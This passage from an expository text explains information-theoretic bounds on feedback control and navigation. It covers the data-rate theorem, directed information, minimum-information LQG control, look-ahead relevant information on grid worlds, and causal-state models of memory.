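With continuous quantities, the bound can identify the best response to a noisy reading. Suppose an object's deviation from its target and the sensor's error are both Gaussian with the same variance, so a reading carries half a bit of information about the deviation. Moving the object back by the full reading replaces the deviation with the sensor's error, which leaves the variance unchanged. Moving it back by half the reading halves the variance, which reduces the entropy by half a bit, the most the bound allows.

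Entropy measures how predictable the final state is, whether or not it is the desired one. A sensor that is always wrong also lets the controller remove all the uncertainty about the bit's final value, but that value is then always 1. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions, which can measure distance from a target.

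### When errors grow at every step

In some systems every available action increases uncertainty, so ΔH_blind is negative and the controller needs information just to keep uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a simple equation with chaotic behaviour, at a setting where uncertainty grows by about 0.59 bits per step. At this setting, a controller whose sensor has a resolution of ε can confine the system to a range no narrower than about 1.5ε. In simulations of roughly 10,000 trajectories, a standard method of controlling chaos came close to this limit with a coarse-grained sensor, but not with a sensor subject to Gaussian noise.

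The data-rate theorem gives the exact threshold for linear systems. In the simplest case, the state x is a single number that doubles at every step unless the controller adds a correction u:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

Suppose the controller can place x within an interval of width L. Each step then goes as follows:

1. A message picks out one of M equal parts of the interval, leaving a width of L/M.
2. The controller chooses a correction that will bring the middle of that part to zero.
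3. The system doubles the remaining width to 2L/M.

With two possible messages, or 1 bit per step, the width stays at L. At a lower rate, it grows without limit. The correction shifts every point by the same amount, so it cannot narrow the interval. Only the messages can narrow it, and R bits can divide it into at most 2^R parts.

If each step also adds a random push from an interval of width w, the new width is 2L/M + w. With 1 bit (M = 2), the width grows by w every step, so the controller needs more than 1 bit. With three possible messages (1.58 bits) the width settles at 3w, and with four (2 bits) it settles at 2w.

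A system with several variables has several modes, directions in which a deviation grows or shrinks by a factor |λ| per step. The factors are the sizes of the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the dynamics. If the factors are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the uncertainty in the two growing modes triples in area at each step, so the controller needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The third mode needs none because it dies out by itself. In general, stabilisation requires

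R > Σ log₂|λ|

where the sum runs over all modes with |λ| ≥ 1. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) attributes one of the more general versions to Tatikonda and Mitter. It attributes to Nair and Evans a version for noisy systems, in which the average squared deviation must stay bounded.

Balancing a small weight on top of a light rod one metre long takes about 4.5 bits per second by this formula. A rod a quarter as long falls twice as fast and needs about 9.

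All this assumes that messages arrive intact. Suppose instead that each message gives x exactly, but the channel loses three in ten. The channel still carries unlimited information on average, but each loss lets the error double. Doubling the error quadruples its square, and since 0.3 × 4 is more than 1, the average squared error grows without limit. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, by Sahai and Mitter, therefore replaces Shannon's capacity with a stricter measure called anytime capacity. It requires the chance of a mistake about any past message to keep falling quickly as time passes, because an old mistake grows until it is corrected. A nerve is a noisy channel, so its bit rate alone is not enough to establish that it could stabilise a movement.

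### Directed information

In a feedback loop, the ordinary mutual information between states and actions can overstate how much the controller senses, because it is symmetric and cannot separate the effect of states on actions from the effect of actions on later states. Suppose a blind controller tosses a coin at each step and pushes a toy car forwards or backwards accordingly. The car's path reveals every toss, so the path and the pushes share 1 bit per step, although the controller has sensed nothing.

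Directed information, a measure due to James Massey, counts only the first effect:

I(Xᵀ → Uᵀ) = Σₜ I(Xᵗ; Uₜ | Uᵗ⁻¹)

Here Xᵗ is all states up to time t, and Uᵗ⁻¹ is all actions before time t. Each term measures how much the new action depends on the states so far, beyond what the earlier actions predict. For the toy car, every term is zero. The mutual information between the full state and action sequences equals the directed information from states to actions plus the directed information from earlier actions to states. This identity is known as conservation of information.

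Conditioning on earlier actions also avoids counting the same information twice. Suppose somebody sets a switch up or down at random, and an agent copies its position for ten steps. The mutual information between state and action is 1 bit at each step, which adds up to 10 bits. The directed information adds up to only 1 bit, because the first action makes the other nine predictable. Remembering the position adds nothing to the directed information, so limits on memory need separate treatment.

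### The least information for a required cost

The data-rate theorem gives the rate at which control becomes possible at all, but an agent usually needs to do better than avoid disaster. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, find the least directed information from states to actions that keeps the average cost at or below a chosen level D. LQG stands for linear dynamics, a cost that is quadratic in deviation and effort, and Gaussian noise. For a system that runs indefinitely, their method has three steps:

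1. Find the best correction for a fully visible state, and from it a matrix Θ that gives the cost of estimation errors in each direction.
2. Among all patterns of estimation error that keep the cost within D, choose the one that takes the least information.
3. Build a noisy sensor y = Cx + v that produces this pattern. A Kalman filter then combines each reading with a prediction from the last estimate, and the controller applies the correction from step 1 to the result.

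The controller can observe the full state, so the sensor may be only a calculation that discards information the task does not require. Step 2 is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves efficiently. Tanaka and his co-authors prove that no other policy, linear or not, achieves the same control cost with less directed information.

For the doubling system one can do the calculation by hand. Let the noise have variance 1 and let corrections be free. If P is the error variance after a reading, the prediction for the next step has an error variance of 4P + 1, which the next reading cuts back to P. This takes ½ log₂((4P + 1)/P) bits. The controller cancels everything it can predict, so the state's average squared deviation V is also 4P + 1, and the least information per step becomes

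1 + ½ log₂(V/(V − 1))

The table compares this with a system in which deviations halve at each step.

| Average squared deviation allowed | Bits per step if deviations double | Bits per step if deviations halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 4.33 | 2.33 |
| 1.1 | 2.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0 |
| any finite amount | just above 1 | 0 |

The last row is the data-rate theorem. Tanaka and colleagues prove that, in general, the minimum directed information falls to the same limit, the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable modes, as the allowed cost grows, however strong the noise. At any finite cost, the minimum also depends on the noise. Binary messages need at least as many bits as the directed information, and a suitable code exceeds this by less than 1 bit plus about 0.75 bits for each direction sensed.

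They also tried the method on a randomly generated system with four state variables, where stability alone takes 1.17 bits per step.

| Allowed cost | Least information (bits per step) | Directions sensed |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 6.13 | 3 |
| 40 | 3.27 | 2 |
| 80 | 1.60 | 1 |

As information becomes scarcer, the best controller stops sensing some directions entirely instead of measuring all four variables less precisely. At a control cost of 80 it senses only one direction, which is almost the same as the one it senses most precisely at 40 and 33. The choice of directions depends on the environment, through the growth rates and the noise, and on the goal, through Θ.

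This goes further than the data-rate theorem, which gives only a minimum rate. A sensor could supply 5 bits per step about a mode that dies out by itself, and the unstable mode would still grow without bound. Of the four kinds of mirroring, the LQG result therefore determines the amount of information and the distinctions drawn. It leaves the geometry of the internal code open, because only the combination CᵀV⁻¹C matters, where V is now the covariance of the sensor's noise. Rotating or stretching the sensor's outputs together with their noise doesn't change the controller's behaviour. The Kalman filter does mirror the system's dynamics, since it contains a copy of the system's equations, but the proof shows only that an optimal controller can take this form, not that a good controller must contain such a model.

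### Fixed sensors, noise and nonlinear systems

*Sensing-Limited Control of Noiseless Linear Systems Under Nonlinear Observations* (2026) points out that standard data-rate theorems assume an ideal encoder. Unlike an engineer choosing what to send over a radio link, an animal has to use the eyes it has. In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore take the sensor as given, and allow it to be nonlinear and have any kind of noise. They prove that the directed information from the unstable part of the state to the sensor readings must still be at least the sum of log₂|λ|.

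Reaching that rate may not be enough, because low entropy does not guarantee a small average squared error. If a sensor reading narrows the position to two precise but widely separated possibilities, little entropy remains but the error is large. Li and colleagues add a term for how far the remaining uncertainty is from Gaussian, and show that exceeding the sum of the original rate and this term is sufficient under a regularity condition. The term is zero for linear sensors with Gaussian noise.

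In linear systems, one formula gives the minimum information rate for holding the state at a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from anywhere. In nonlinear systems these are different problems, according to *Invariance Properties*, and no single threshold covers them all. Directed information is still a useful benchmark. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) shows that if a given control cost requires at least F bits of directed information per step, an actual code can achieve that cost with at most log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 more bits per step. For F = 10 this is less than 6 extra bits.

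Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, derive a bound that also covers noisy nonlinear systems. The controller's information rate, measured by transfer entropy (a close relative of directed information), must be at least the rate at which the system's entropy would start to rise if the controller were switched off. Unlike the data-rate theorem, the bound also applies to a stable but noisy system when the task is to keep it within a narrower spread than it has without control. When the task calls for a wider spread than that, the bound can be negative, in which case it sets no minimum information rate for the controller.

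Suppose noise flips a bit about once a second, whichever state it is in, and a controller tries to keep it at 0. Keeping it there 70% of the time requires at least 0.49 bits of information per second, 90% requires 2.5 and 99% requires 6.5. The controller that meets the 70% target with the least information sometimes flips a correct bit. On average, noise makes a correct bit wrong 0.7 times a second and corrects a wrong one 0.3 times, while the controller corrects the bit 0.7 times a second and makes it wrong 0.3 times. A controller that never flipped a correct bit would need only 0.4 flips a second, but it would use more information because it could act only when the bit was certain to be wrong.

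Leighton and colleagues prove that undoing the noise in this probabilistic way is optimal whenever the noise acts the same in every state, and find it close to optimal in several other systems. They also apply the bound to bacteria swimming towards food while random turning knocks them off course. A bacterium senses roughly whether the concentration is rising or falling, but not whether it has veered left or right. With only this signal and a low information rate, the best strategy is to reverse direction more often when heading the wrong way, which requires no memory. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and *Vibrio cholerae* reverse, and estimates of the information rate in swimming bacteria are around 0.01 bits per second, low enough for the result to be relevant. But *E. coli* instead tumbles into a new random direction, which performs markedly worse than the best steering the bound allows. The reversing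 species fit the idea that evolution brings organisms close to the informational optimum, but *E. coli* is a reason not to assume that it always does.

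## Information costs over a whole course of action

Minimising information one decision at a time can mislead, as Van Dijk shows with the example of a driver who has to get to the far side of a city. At the first crossing, driving straight on takes no thought but leads into the centre, where one difficult junction follows another. The orbital road avoids those junctions but starts at a complicated roundabout. A driver who minimises information only at the first crossing would go straight on, and would then need more information over the whole trip.

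Relevant information is the number of bits that pass from state to action in an average step. An agent's actions also affect which states it will meet later, and therefore how many bits it will need there. The value function already accounts for these later effects on reward, and an equivalent function is needed for information.

### Pricing a route

Suppose the short way to a goal takes 6 steps and passes three junctions, each of which takes one bit of information to get right. The long way takes 8 steps and involves no decisions. If one bit costs as much as 1/β steps, the totals are

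short way: 6 + 3/β
long way: 8

The agent should take the long way when 3/β is greater than 2, meaning that a bit counts for more than two thirds of a step. At half a step per bit, the short way totals 7.5 and is still better. At one step per bit, it totals 9, so the long way is better.

If a roundabout that takes k bits is added at the start of the long way, the long way is better only if (3 − k)/β is greater than 2. With a one-bit roundabout, a bit has to count for more than one step, and with a two-bit roundabout, more than two steps. An agent that considers only the decision in front of it compares k bits with none, so information costs always push it towards the short way.

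This calculation treats the information needed at each junction as fixed, but in the theory it depends on the agent's habit, its average behaviour over all states. If the agent must turn left at all three junctions and turns left nearly everywhere else, it needs almost no information to make those turns.

### Look-ahead relevant information

To count later costs, van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, borrowed the recursive form of the value function. In van Dijk's later version, the look-ahead information of a state s under a policy π is

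J(s) = D(π(·|s)‖p) + γ Σ p(s′|s) J(s′)

The first term measures how far the agent's behaviour in s departs from its habit p(a). The second is the expected look-ahead information of the next state, discounted by γ. Look-ahead relevant information is the minimum look-ahead information among all policies that reach a required level of performance.

The 2011 version had no discount, and its first term was instead the drop in uncertainty about the action, H(A) − H(A|s). Both terms give the same mutual information when averaged over states, but the drop can be negative in a single state. Suppose an agent goes straight 90% of the time overall and turns otherwise, but in one state does each with equal probability. Its uncertainty is higher in that state, so the drop is −0.53 bits. In a sum over time, this negative amount would cancel information the agent had already taken in. Van Dijk adopted the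 divergence because it is never negative; for the same state it gives 0.74 bits.

The policy that minimises look-ahead information is again exponential, with an added penalty for actions that lead to demanding states:

π(a|s) = p(a) exp[βQ(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) J(s′)] / Z(s)

The discount limits how much an agent will do now to make its future easier. Suppose the three junctions on the short way come at its second, fourth and sixth steps. With γ = 0.8, their discounted total from the start is only 1.64 bits, so a roundabout way that requires two bits is no longer worth taking, even if time does not matter.

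Van Dijk first replaced the original method's equal weighting of states with the frequencies at which the agent visits them, recalculating these each time the policy changed, and then built a small world in which this correction fails. Two routes of equal length lead to the goal. On the upper route, the agent has to alternate between actions 1 and 2, while on the lower route either action works at every step. Always choosing action 2 leads the agent along the lower route and takes no information.

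Neither one-step method finds this solution when started from random policies. As long as the agent sometimes takes the upper route, it uses both actions about equally often. Its habit is then an even mixture, so choosing a route at random takes the least information at the start. Both methods settle on this policy, which takes a third of a bit per step. The look-ahead method finds the policy that takes none, because it also counts the information the upper route will require later.

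### Avoiding uncertainty

Van Dijk and Polani tested the method on a simulated agent that crosses a world of 40 by 17 cells from west to east. At each step it jumps north-east, east or south-east. Four pathways, each three cells wide, lead across open water. The northernmost is land, the middle two consist of lily pads, and the southernmost is land with a strip of water at its far end. The agent normally loses 1 point per jump, but it loses 10 if it falls into the water. Jumps from land go where the agent aims, but half the jumps from a lily pad end one cell too far north or south.

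An agent that stays dry can do equally well on the northern land route and on the lily pads. But on the pads only one action is best in each cell, so the agent has to know exactly where it is. On land it usually has several equally good actions and can stay close to its habit.

Van Dijk found that an agent performing optimally needed 1.04 bits per step with the original method, 1.01 with recalculated state frequencies and 0.76 with the look-ahead method. The one-step agent divided its northern crossings about equally between the land and the lily pads. The look-ahead agent took the land route whenever it could, but had to take in more information during the first five steps to make sure it reached the right pathway.

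The advantage is largest when performance has to be perfect. Van Dijk and Polani measured performance as the expected total reward, which is −19 at best in this world. The saving was 25% at that level, about 10% at −22.8, and zero at −25. At the lowest values of β, the look-ahead method did slightly worse than the one-step method. They could not determine whether the algorithm had stopped at a local optimum or look-ahead information only partly reflects the information actually required. The method therefore finds good policies but does not guarantee that they require the least information possible.

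The experiment also shows that assuming fixed state frequencies can understate a policy's information cost. With all cells counted equally, the original method gave a cost of 0.86 bits per step for its best policy, but the cost was 1.07 bits per step with the frequencies that the policy actually produced.

### Clearing obstacles

In van Dijk's other scenario, the agent changes the world to make its task easier. It patrols a circular track with three lanes, taking ten steps per round. At each step it moves forward and either stays in its lane or changes to a neighbouring one. It can go around the six obstacles on the track or push them down as it moves, and a fallen obstacle has a 10% chance of coming back up after each round. The agent earns 1 point for completing a round and loses 0.1 for pushing where no obstacle is standing.

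Dodging the obstacles and pushing them down earn the same reward. Three methods all reached the best possible performance, but with very different behaviour:

| Method | Information (bits per step) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.83 | wanders between lanes, sometimes pushing and sometimes dodging |
| One-step information | 0.45 | steers around the obstacles |
| Look-ahead information | 0.13 | stays in one lane and pushes down the two obstacles in it |

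Pushing departs from the agent's habit, so it takes extra information at that moment. But the obstacle then stays down for ten rounds on average, during which the agent can go straight on. The one-step method counts the extra information but not this later benefit. An agent that learned from experience, without a model of the track, reached the same solution. It avoided pushing at first, pushed more often as it learned the later benefit, and ended at about two pushes per hundred steps.

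Looking ahead accounts for less than the full 93% drop from 1.83 to 0.13 bits, because the reward-only agent had no reason to save information. Compared with the one-step method, looking ahead saves about 70%. The saving depends on the numbers chosen for the scenario. Van Dijk expects it to vanish if obstacles return too quickly or if γ is too low, because clearing an obstacle would then take more information than it saves.

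### The environment's share

Tishby and Polani's information-to-go counts the information that the agent and its environment process together. It starts from a given state and action and measures how far the future departs from a prior expectation in which every later state and action is independent of the others. As Archer and colleagues explain, this total splits into two kinds of terms, averaged over possible futures:

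environment's response: log₂ [p(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)]
agent's decision: log₂ [π(a′|s′)/p̂(a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes there, and p̂ denotes the prior expectation. The environment's response is the information an observer would gain by seeing which state the action led to.

If each action has only one possible outcome and the prior treats all N states as equally likely, the environment's response contributes log₂ N bits at every step, or 4 bits in a world of 16 cells. If none of the three junctions is at the start, the short way in the route example has an information-to-go of 6 × 4 + 3 = 27 bits, and the long way has 8 × 4 = 32. The agent should then take the short way whatever weight it gives to information, because the environment's terms add a further penalty for each step.

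Archer and colleagues wanted to keep the cost of deciding separate from the cost of travelling. Their measure, Decision Information, leaves out the environment's response and includes the decision in the current state:

I_D(s) = average of [log₂ (π(a|s)/p̂(a)) + I_D(s′)]

The main differences between the three measures are as follows.

| | Look-ahead information | Information-to-go | Decision Information |
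|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's response | left out | included | left out |
| Decision in the current state | included | left out | included |
| Later steps | discounted by γ in van Dijk's version | count fully | count fully |
| State frequencies behind the habit | all visits under the policy, with a restart after each goal | all states equal | chance of finding the agent there on its way to the goal |

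Look-ahead information and Decision Information are closely related, but they weight the states differently. Suppose a corridor has three cells before the goal, and the agent starts in each of them equally often and always walks forward. It visits the cell beside the goal in every run, the middle cell in two runs out of three, and the far cell in one in three. Leaving out the goal, van Dijk's version pools all the visits and weights the three cells 50%, 33% and 17%. Archer and colleagues weight every run equally, whatever its length, which gives 61%, 28% and 11%. Decisions close to the goal therefore influence the habit more in their version.

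### Distances that include the cost of deciding

If every step costs 1, the cost of the best route from one place to another behaves like a distance. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two places are the same. It also satisfies the triangle inequality. Going from s to g costs no more than going from s to a stop s′ and then from s′ to g, because any route through s′ is one of the possible routes to g.

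Unlike an ordinary distance, this cost can depend on direction, for example on a slope or in one-way streets. Mathematicians call such a direction-dependent distance a quasimetric. Archer and colleagues extend it by adding the cost of information:

F = expected number of steps + Decision Information/β

They call F the free energy, after the similar quantity in physics, and use it as the distance between two places for an agent with limited information.

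The information an agent needs to travel between two cells can depend on the direction of travel, even on a plain grid. On a 5 by 5 grid with moves in four directions, the corner and the centre are 4 steps apart either way. At β = 100, where the agent makes almost no mistakes, travelling from the centre to the corner takes 1.42 bits and travelling back takes 5.42. The trip to the corner takes less information because the walls there stop the agent from overshooting, while the centre has no walls.

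Because of the habit, the agent can need different amounts of information to enter the goal from different neighbouring cells. When the goal lies between the centre and the south-east corner, most of the grid is north or west of it, so the agent mostly moves south and east. Entering the goal from the cell above takes 1.35 bits, while entering from the cell below takes 3.22 bits because a move north goes against the habit.

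Van Dijk's blind agents also did far better with a goal in the corner than in the centre. Suppose a blind agent starts in the north-west corner of the 5 by 5 grid and goes south or east at random. Moves into a wall leave it where it is, so it always reaches the south-east corner, taking about 10.2 steps on average instead of the minimum of 8. But it passes through the centre in only three runs out of eight.

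As information counts for more, corners therefore become relatively close and the middle relatively far away. Archer and colleagues calculated F between all pairs of cells on an 11 by 11 grid with moves in eight directions, then plotted the cells so that distances on the plot matched F as closely as possible. At β = 100 the plot was a flat grid. As β fell to 5, 0.3 and 0.1, the corners moved towards each other until the grid looked like a net wrapped around a ball.

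The plots average the two directions of each trip, so they don't show the asymmetry, which is most noticeable between the centre and the corners. The shape also depends on the simulation's rules. An agent that bumps into a wall loses only one time step. Archer and colleagues point out that a heavy penalty for collisions would push the corners outwards instead.

### Pivot states and infodesics

Some cells act as hubs. If the agent can move diagonally on a 7 by 7 grid with a goal in the top right corner, many routes are equally short. At β = 100 the agent prefers routes that lead onto the diagonal through the goal, where its next move matches its habit. While it is under way, its chance of being on the cell diagonally next to the goal is about 20%, compared with about 2% if all cells were equally likely. Even an agent that starts in the top left corner usually leaves the edge to pass through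 this cell, which does not lengthen its route.

With less information, at β = 0.07, the corners become hubs. For one starting cell and a goal diagonally next to the centre, going to the nearest corner and then along the diagonal reduces the total cost by about 19%. Archer and colleagues compare this with two mountaineering techniques for poor visibility. A walker looking for a hut beside a fence aims well to one side of the hut ("aiming off"), so they know which way to turn when they reach the fence. Following the fence to the hut ("handrailing") then takes very little attention.

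A walker who takes the shortest path to a village also reaches every place along it by a shortest path, and the costs of the separate legs add up to the cost of the whole trip. When the cost is F, Archer and colleagues call a sequence of places with this property an infodesic, after "geodesic", the general term for a path that plays the role of a straight line.

The purest infodesic is the route of an agent that chooses a direction and then follows it without looking, reaching everything along the way with no further decisions. In most other cases, exact infodesics are rare. Limited agents act partly at random, so often only the start and the goal satisfy the condition, and the places on an infodesic need not be neighbours. Archer and colleagues therefore also accept sequences whose leg costs add up to nearly, rather than exactly, the cost of the whole trip. When they searched the 7 by 7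 grid at β = 0.07 for intermediate stops that changed the cost by less than 5%, corners appeared most often, followed by cells on the edges and diagonals. At β = 100, the route between the two top corners with a stop at the hub beside the goal meets the condition to within 0.05%.

### Where the triangle inequality fails

When the cost of a trip includes information, adding a stop can greatly reduce the total, which violates the triangle inequality. In the clearest example, β is 0.01, which gives information a very large weight in the cost, and the agent wants to go from the top left corner to the cell immediately to its right. The direct trip has a cost of 73.9. Going first to the cell diagonally below the corner and then to the goal reduces the total to 10.92, which is 85% lower.

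With the penalty on information this high, the agent has to behave almost identically in every cell. For this goal, its habit consists mainly of moves to the left and diagonally up to the right, which work well from most of the grid but run into a wall in the corner. The agent makes the one move it needs there with a probability of only 1.6%, so it spends about 60 steps stuck. If it has a separate goal for the first leg, it also gets a separate habit, which takes it out of the corner quickly.

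An agent with two policies has to know which one is in force, and Archer and colleagues attribute the saving to F leaving out this information. They conjecture that adding the cost of switching would restore a relaxed form of the triangle inequality. In this example the saving is 63 steps, and at this trade-off between steps and information, less than one bit about the current leg would cancel it.

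They also prove that the inequality holds whenever the two legs share no cells except the stop. The proof joins the policies for the two legs into one. If the trip with the stop required less information than the direct trip, the joined policy would require less than the best direct policy, which is a contradiction. But the proof uses the same habit for both legs and for the joined policy, whereas Decision Information uses a habit fitted separately to each goal.

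An L-shaped corridor shows why this matters. Three cells lead east to a corner cell, and three more lead north from the corner. The agent starts in the westernmost cell, and its goal is the northernmost. β is so high that the agent makes almost no mistakes.

- **To the corner cell:** agents that start in the other arm have to go south, so the habit is half east and half south. Three steps east take 3 bits.
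- **From the corner cell to the goal:** the habit is 81% north and 19% east, because some agents start in the first arm. Three steps north take 0.9 bits.
- **The whole trip at once:** the habit is again 81% north and 19% east. The three steps east now take 7.1 bits and the three steps north 0.9, which makes about 8.1 (before rounding).

Stopping at the corner cell reduces the information needed for the same six steps from 8.1 bits to 3.9. This happens even though the legs do not overlap, so the theorem does not hold for habits fitted to each goal.

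If the agent uses one fixed habit for every trip, the inequality holds even when the legs overlap. The information cost of a move then depends only on the current cell and on how the agent chooses there. The way to continue to the goal with the lowest information cost is the same whichever leg the agent is on, so dividing the trip cannot lower the total. The failures therefore come from letting the agent change its habit at no information cost, and they can occur without overlapping legs.

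### Spatial categories

Limits on information can also divide space into regions. *Space Emerges from What We Know* (Catenacci Volpi and Polani, 2020), which Archer and colleagues cite, studies the spatial categories that these limits produce. Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck both show how such categories can arise.

Suppose an agent has to keep track of its position in a row of eight equally likely cells, and the error is the distance between its estimate and its true position. With no information, its best guess is off by 2 cells on average. One bit that separates the left half from the right half reduces the average error to 1, and two bits that divide the row into four pairs of adjacent cells reduce it to 0.5. A bit that separates odd cells from even ones leaves the error at 2. Under a tight limit, the useful categories are therefore blocks of adjacent cells, which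 additional bits divide into smaller blocks. These categories follow the layout of the row because the error is measured by distance.

The information bottleneck does not need such a measure. Suppose there are two rooms with two cells each. At every step the agent stays in its room with probability 0.9, and it is equally likely to end up in either cell of the room it stays in or moves to. Its current cell carries 0.53 bits of information about its next one. A one-bit summary that records only the room keeps all of that information, while one that groups each cell with a cell from the other room keeps none, so the category "room" comes from how the agent moves.

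### What the induced geometry mirrors

With these spatial categories, the match lies in which places the agent distinguishes. It separates places that differ for its purpose and merges the rest, as the forager did with the signs at the fork. An information limit selects these distinctions from structure already present in the task or the movements.

The results of Archer and colleagues do not establish that the shape of an agent's internal code matches the shape of the world, although their geometry looks more like such a match. The researcher calculates the cost F from the agent's best behaviour. An agent can behave this way using only a list of action probabilities for each cell and goal, without storing any distances. Archer and colleagues also state that their approach implies no symmetry or equivariance, so a strategy that works in one region need not work in another.

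If an agent did store these distances, its map would differ systematically from the physical layout. Opposite corners of a room would be close together because they are easy to find. If collisions carried a heavy penalty, the same corners would be far apart. Such a map would represent the effort of getting around, which depends on the agent's goals and available movements as well as on the room. Archer and colleagues speculate that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, might be sensitive to this kind of geometry. They propose to test this by asking people who have navigated a virtual maze to estimate the distances between places in it.

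## What memory must carry

Anything in an agent's past that affects its future behaviour has to pass through its memory, so memory is a channel from past to future. The agents on the grids had no memory, so they had to take in everything they needed at each step. Memory only reduces how much an agent has to take in if it can see its whole world, but an agent in a partly hidden world needs memory because its current view is not enough to predict what will happen next.

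### Deciding in two stages

Van Dijk studies the first case on a small grid where an agent moves north, east, south or west. To take a shortest route to its goal, the agent needs at least 1.39 bits of information about its location per step.

He first splits the decision in two. The agent uses its location W to choose an option O, a preliminary decision with two possible values. It then chooses its action A using the option and some further information about its location. The total is

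I(W;A,O) = I(W;O) + I(W;A|O)

where the first term is the information that goes into the option and the second is what the action still needs. The same total also equals I(W;A) + I(W;O|A), and the last term is never negative, so splitting a decision can never reduce the total. It can only spread the load.

To find the best split, van Dijk minimises the total while limiting the second stage to a fixed number of bits. He proves that this is an information bottleneck, in which the option summarises the location and must help predict the action. An equal split needs 0.82 bits per stage, well below 1.39, but raises the total to 1.64. The option then separates cells where the agent should go east from cells where it should go west, and the second stage deals with north and south.

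The extra quarter of a bit comes from ties. Suppose a forager sees one of three equally likely signs, one for left, one for right and one that accepts either. At the third sign it turns at random, so its turn carries 0.67 bits about the sign. Now add a first stage that makes a preliminary choice, the option, by the same rule but with its own coin toss. That stage takes in 0.67 bits, and the turn needs another 0.32 because the two tosses can disagree at the third sign. The total is 0.98 bits when summed before rounding. A second stage that followed the option at that sign would not need the extra information, but in van Dijk's model the option only informs the action and does not influence it. The increase therefore depends partly on this assumption, but the total cannot fall even without it.

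### Remembering the last action

An agent that has just gone east will often have to go east again, so its earlier actions partly predict its next one. Directed information leaves out whatever those earlier actions already predict. For the policy that needs 1.39 bits without memory, van Dijk estimates a directed information of only 0.064 bits per step. An agent that remembered all its actions could therefore do without 95% of the information it takes in. He attributes part of this reduction to the grid being deterministic, because an agent that knows where it started can work out its position from its moves.

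An agent that remembers only its last action needs 1.14 bits. It can reduce this to 1.07 bits by making each action more informative about the next, for example by always going east after going south. But the first step, when it has nothing to remember yet, then needs 1.46 bits instead of 1.39. If the agent loses its memory every second step, the best compromise is 1.41 bits on the steps without memory and 1.09 on the steps with it.

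These figures measure the information the agent takes in from the world, not what it stores. Remembering which of four moves came last can take up to 2 bits, of which only about a quarter of a bit helps with the next move.

Van Dijk's third model combines both ideas. The agent chooses among four options and remembers its choice for one more step, so the same information can serve two actions. When the option carries more than about 1 bit, the agent takes in slightly less information per step on average than the simple agent, and each stage also needs less than 1.39 bits. Van Dijk calls this a free lunch, but concedes that the gain is arguably not significant. His algorithm also failed to find valid solutions over part of the range. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that such an arrangement can exist than that it saves much information.

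### Belief states and causal states

In a partly hidden world, the standard summary of the past is the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has done and seen. After an action a and a sensation s, the new belief is

b′(w′) ∝ p(s|w′) Σ p(w′|w,a) b(w)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that make the sensation more likely. Two histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same predictions, so the agent can forget everything except its belief.

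A belief can still contain more than prediction requires. If a locked cupboard never affects anything the agent can observe, beliefs about its contents make no difference to what the agent should expect. Causal states remove this surplus. As Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, define them for an environment, two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

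Pr(future observations | future actions, h) = Pr(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every possible sequence of future actions.

A memory that loses no predictive power must have at least as many states as there are causal states. If two histories leave such a memory in the same state, its predictions after both must be the same, so the histories share a causal state. Each state of the memory therefore lies inside a single causal state. Causal states are also easy to update, because the current one, together with the latest action and observation, determines the next.

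A lamp that never flashes twice in a row shows how far causal states can compress a history. After a dark step, the lamp flashes half the time. There are 144 possible histories of ten steps, but only two causal states, "just flashed" and "just dark". The lamp flashes on a third of all steps, so remembering the causal state takes 0.92 bits. This memory gives only 0.25 bits of information about the next step. Even the smallest perfect predictor therefore sometimes has to store much more information than it can predict.

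In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) describe a cognitive agent as one that builds this minimal predictor of its environment. Their agent only observes, so there is just one process to predict. When an agent also acts, there is more than one, and it matters which one its memory is supposed to predict.

### Three models of one interaction

Baltieri and colleagues distinguish three models, each with its own causal states. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions. An agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together, without outside input. All three group the same histories, but by different predictions, so their states need not coincide.

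Their example has a hidden bit and two actions. "Reset" replaces the bit with a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent sees the bit through a noisy sensor, whose error rate can be anything between 0 and 50%. At an error rate of 10%, each observation multiplies or divides the odds that the bit is 1 by nine.

After a reset, a first observation of 1 raises the belief that the bit is 1 from 50% to 90%. If the agent holds and sees 1 again, the belief becomes 98.8%, and after a third 1 it is 99.9%. The probability of seeing 1 after another hold is different for each belief, at 82%, 89.0% and 89.9% respectively. With more 1s, this probability approaches 90% but never reaches it. Since an environment model has to cover arbitrarily long runs of holding, it needs infinitely many causal states.

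The agent in the example is a simple controller with three modes:

1. In the first mode it resets the bit and moves to the second.
2. In the second mode it holds. If it then sees 1, it moves to the third mode, and if it sees 0, it returns to the first.
3. In the third mode it holds once more and returns to the first.

The agent model has exactly these three states. The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so only a few beliefs can arise while it runs, and the joint model has five states.

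| Next action | Belief that the bit is 1 | Chance of seeing 1 next |
|---|---|---|
| reset | irrelevant | 50% |
| first hold | 90% | 82% |
| first hold | 10% | 18% |
| second hold | 98.8% | 89% |
| second hold | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the belief no longer matters because the coming reset will erase the bit. The joint model can therefore merge the histories that lead there, even though they produce different beliefs. The environment model has to keep them separate because the agent might hold instead.

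Given how often these states occur, remembering the joint state takes 2.06 bits on average, while remembering the controller's mode takes 1.52. The controller runs without tracking the belief.

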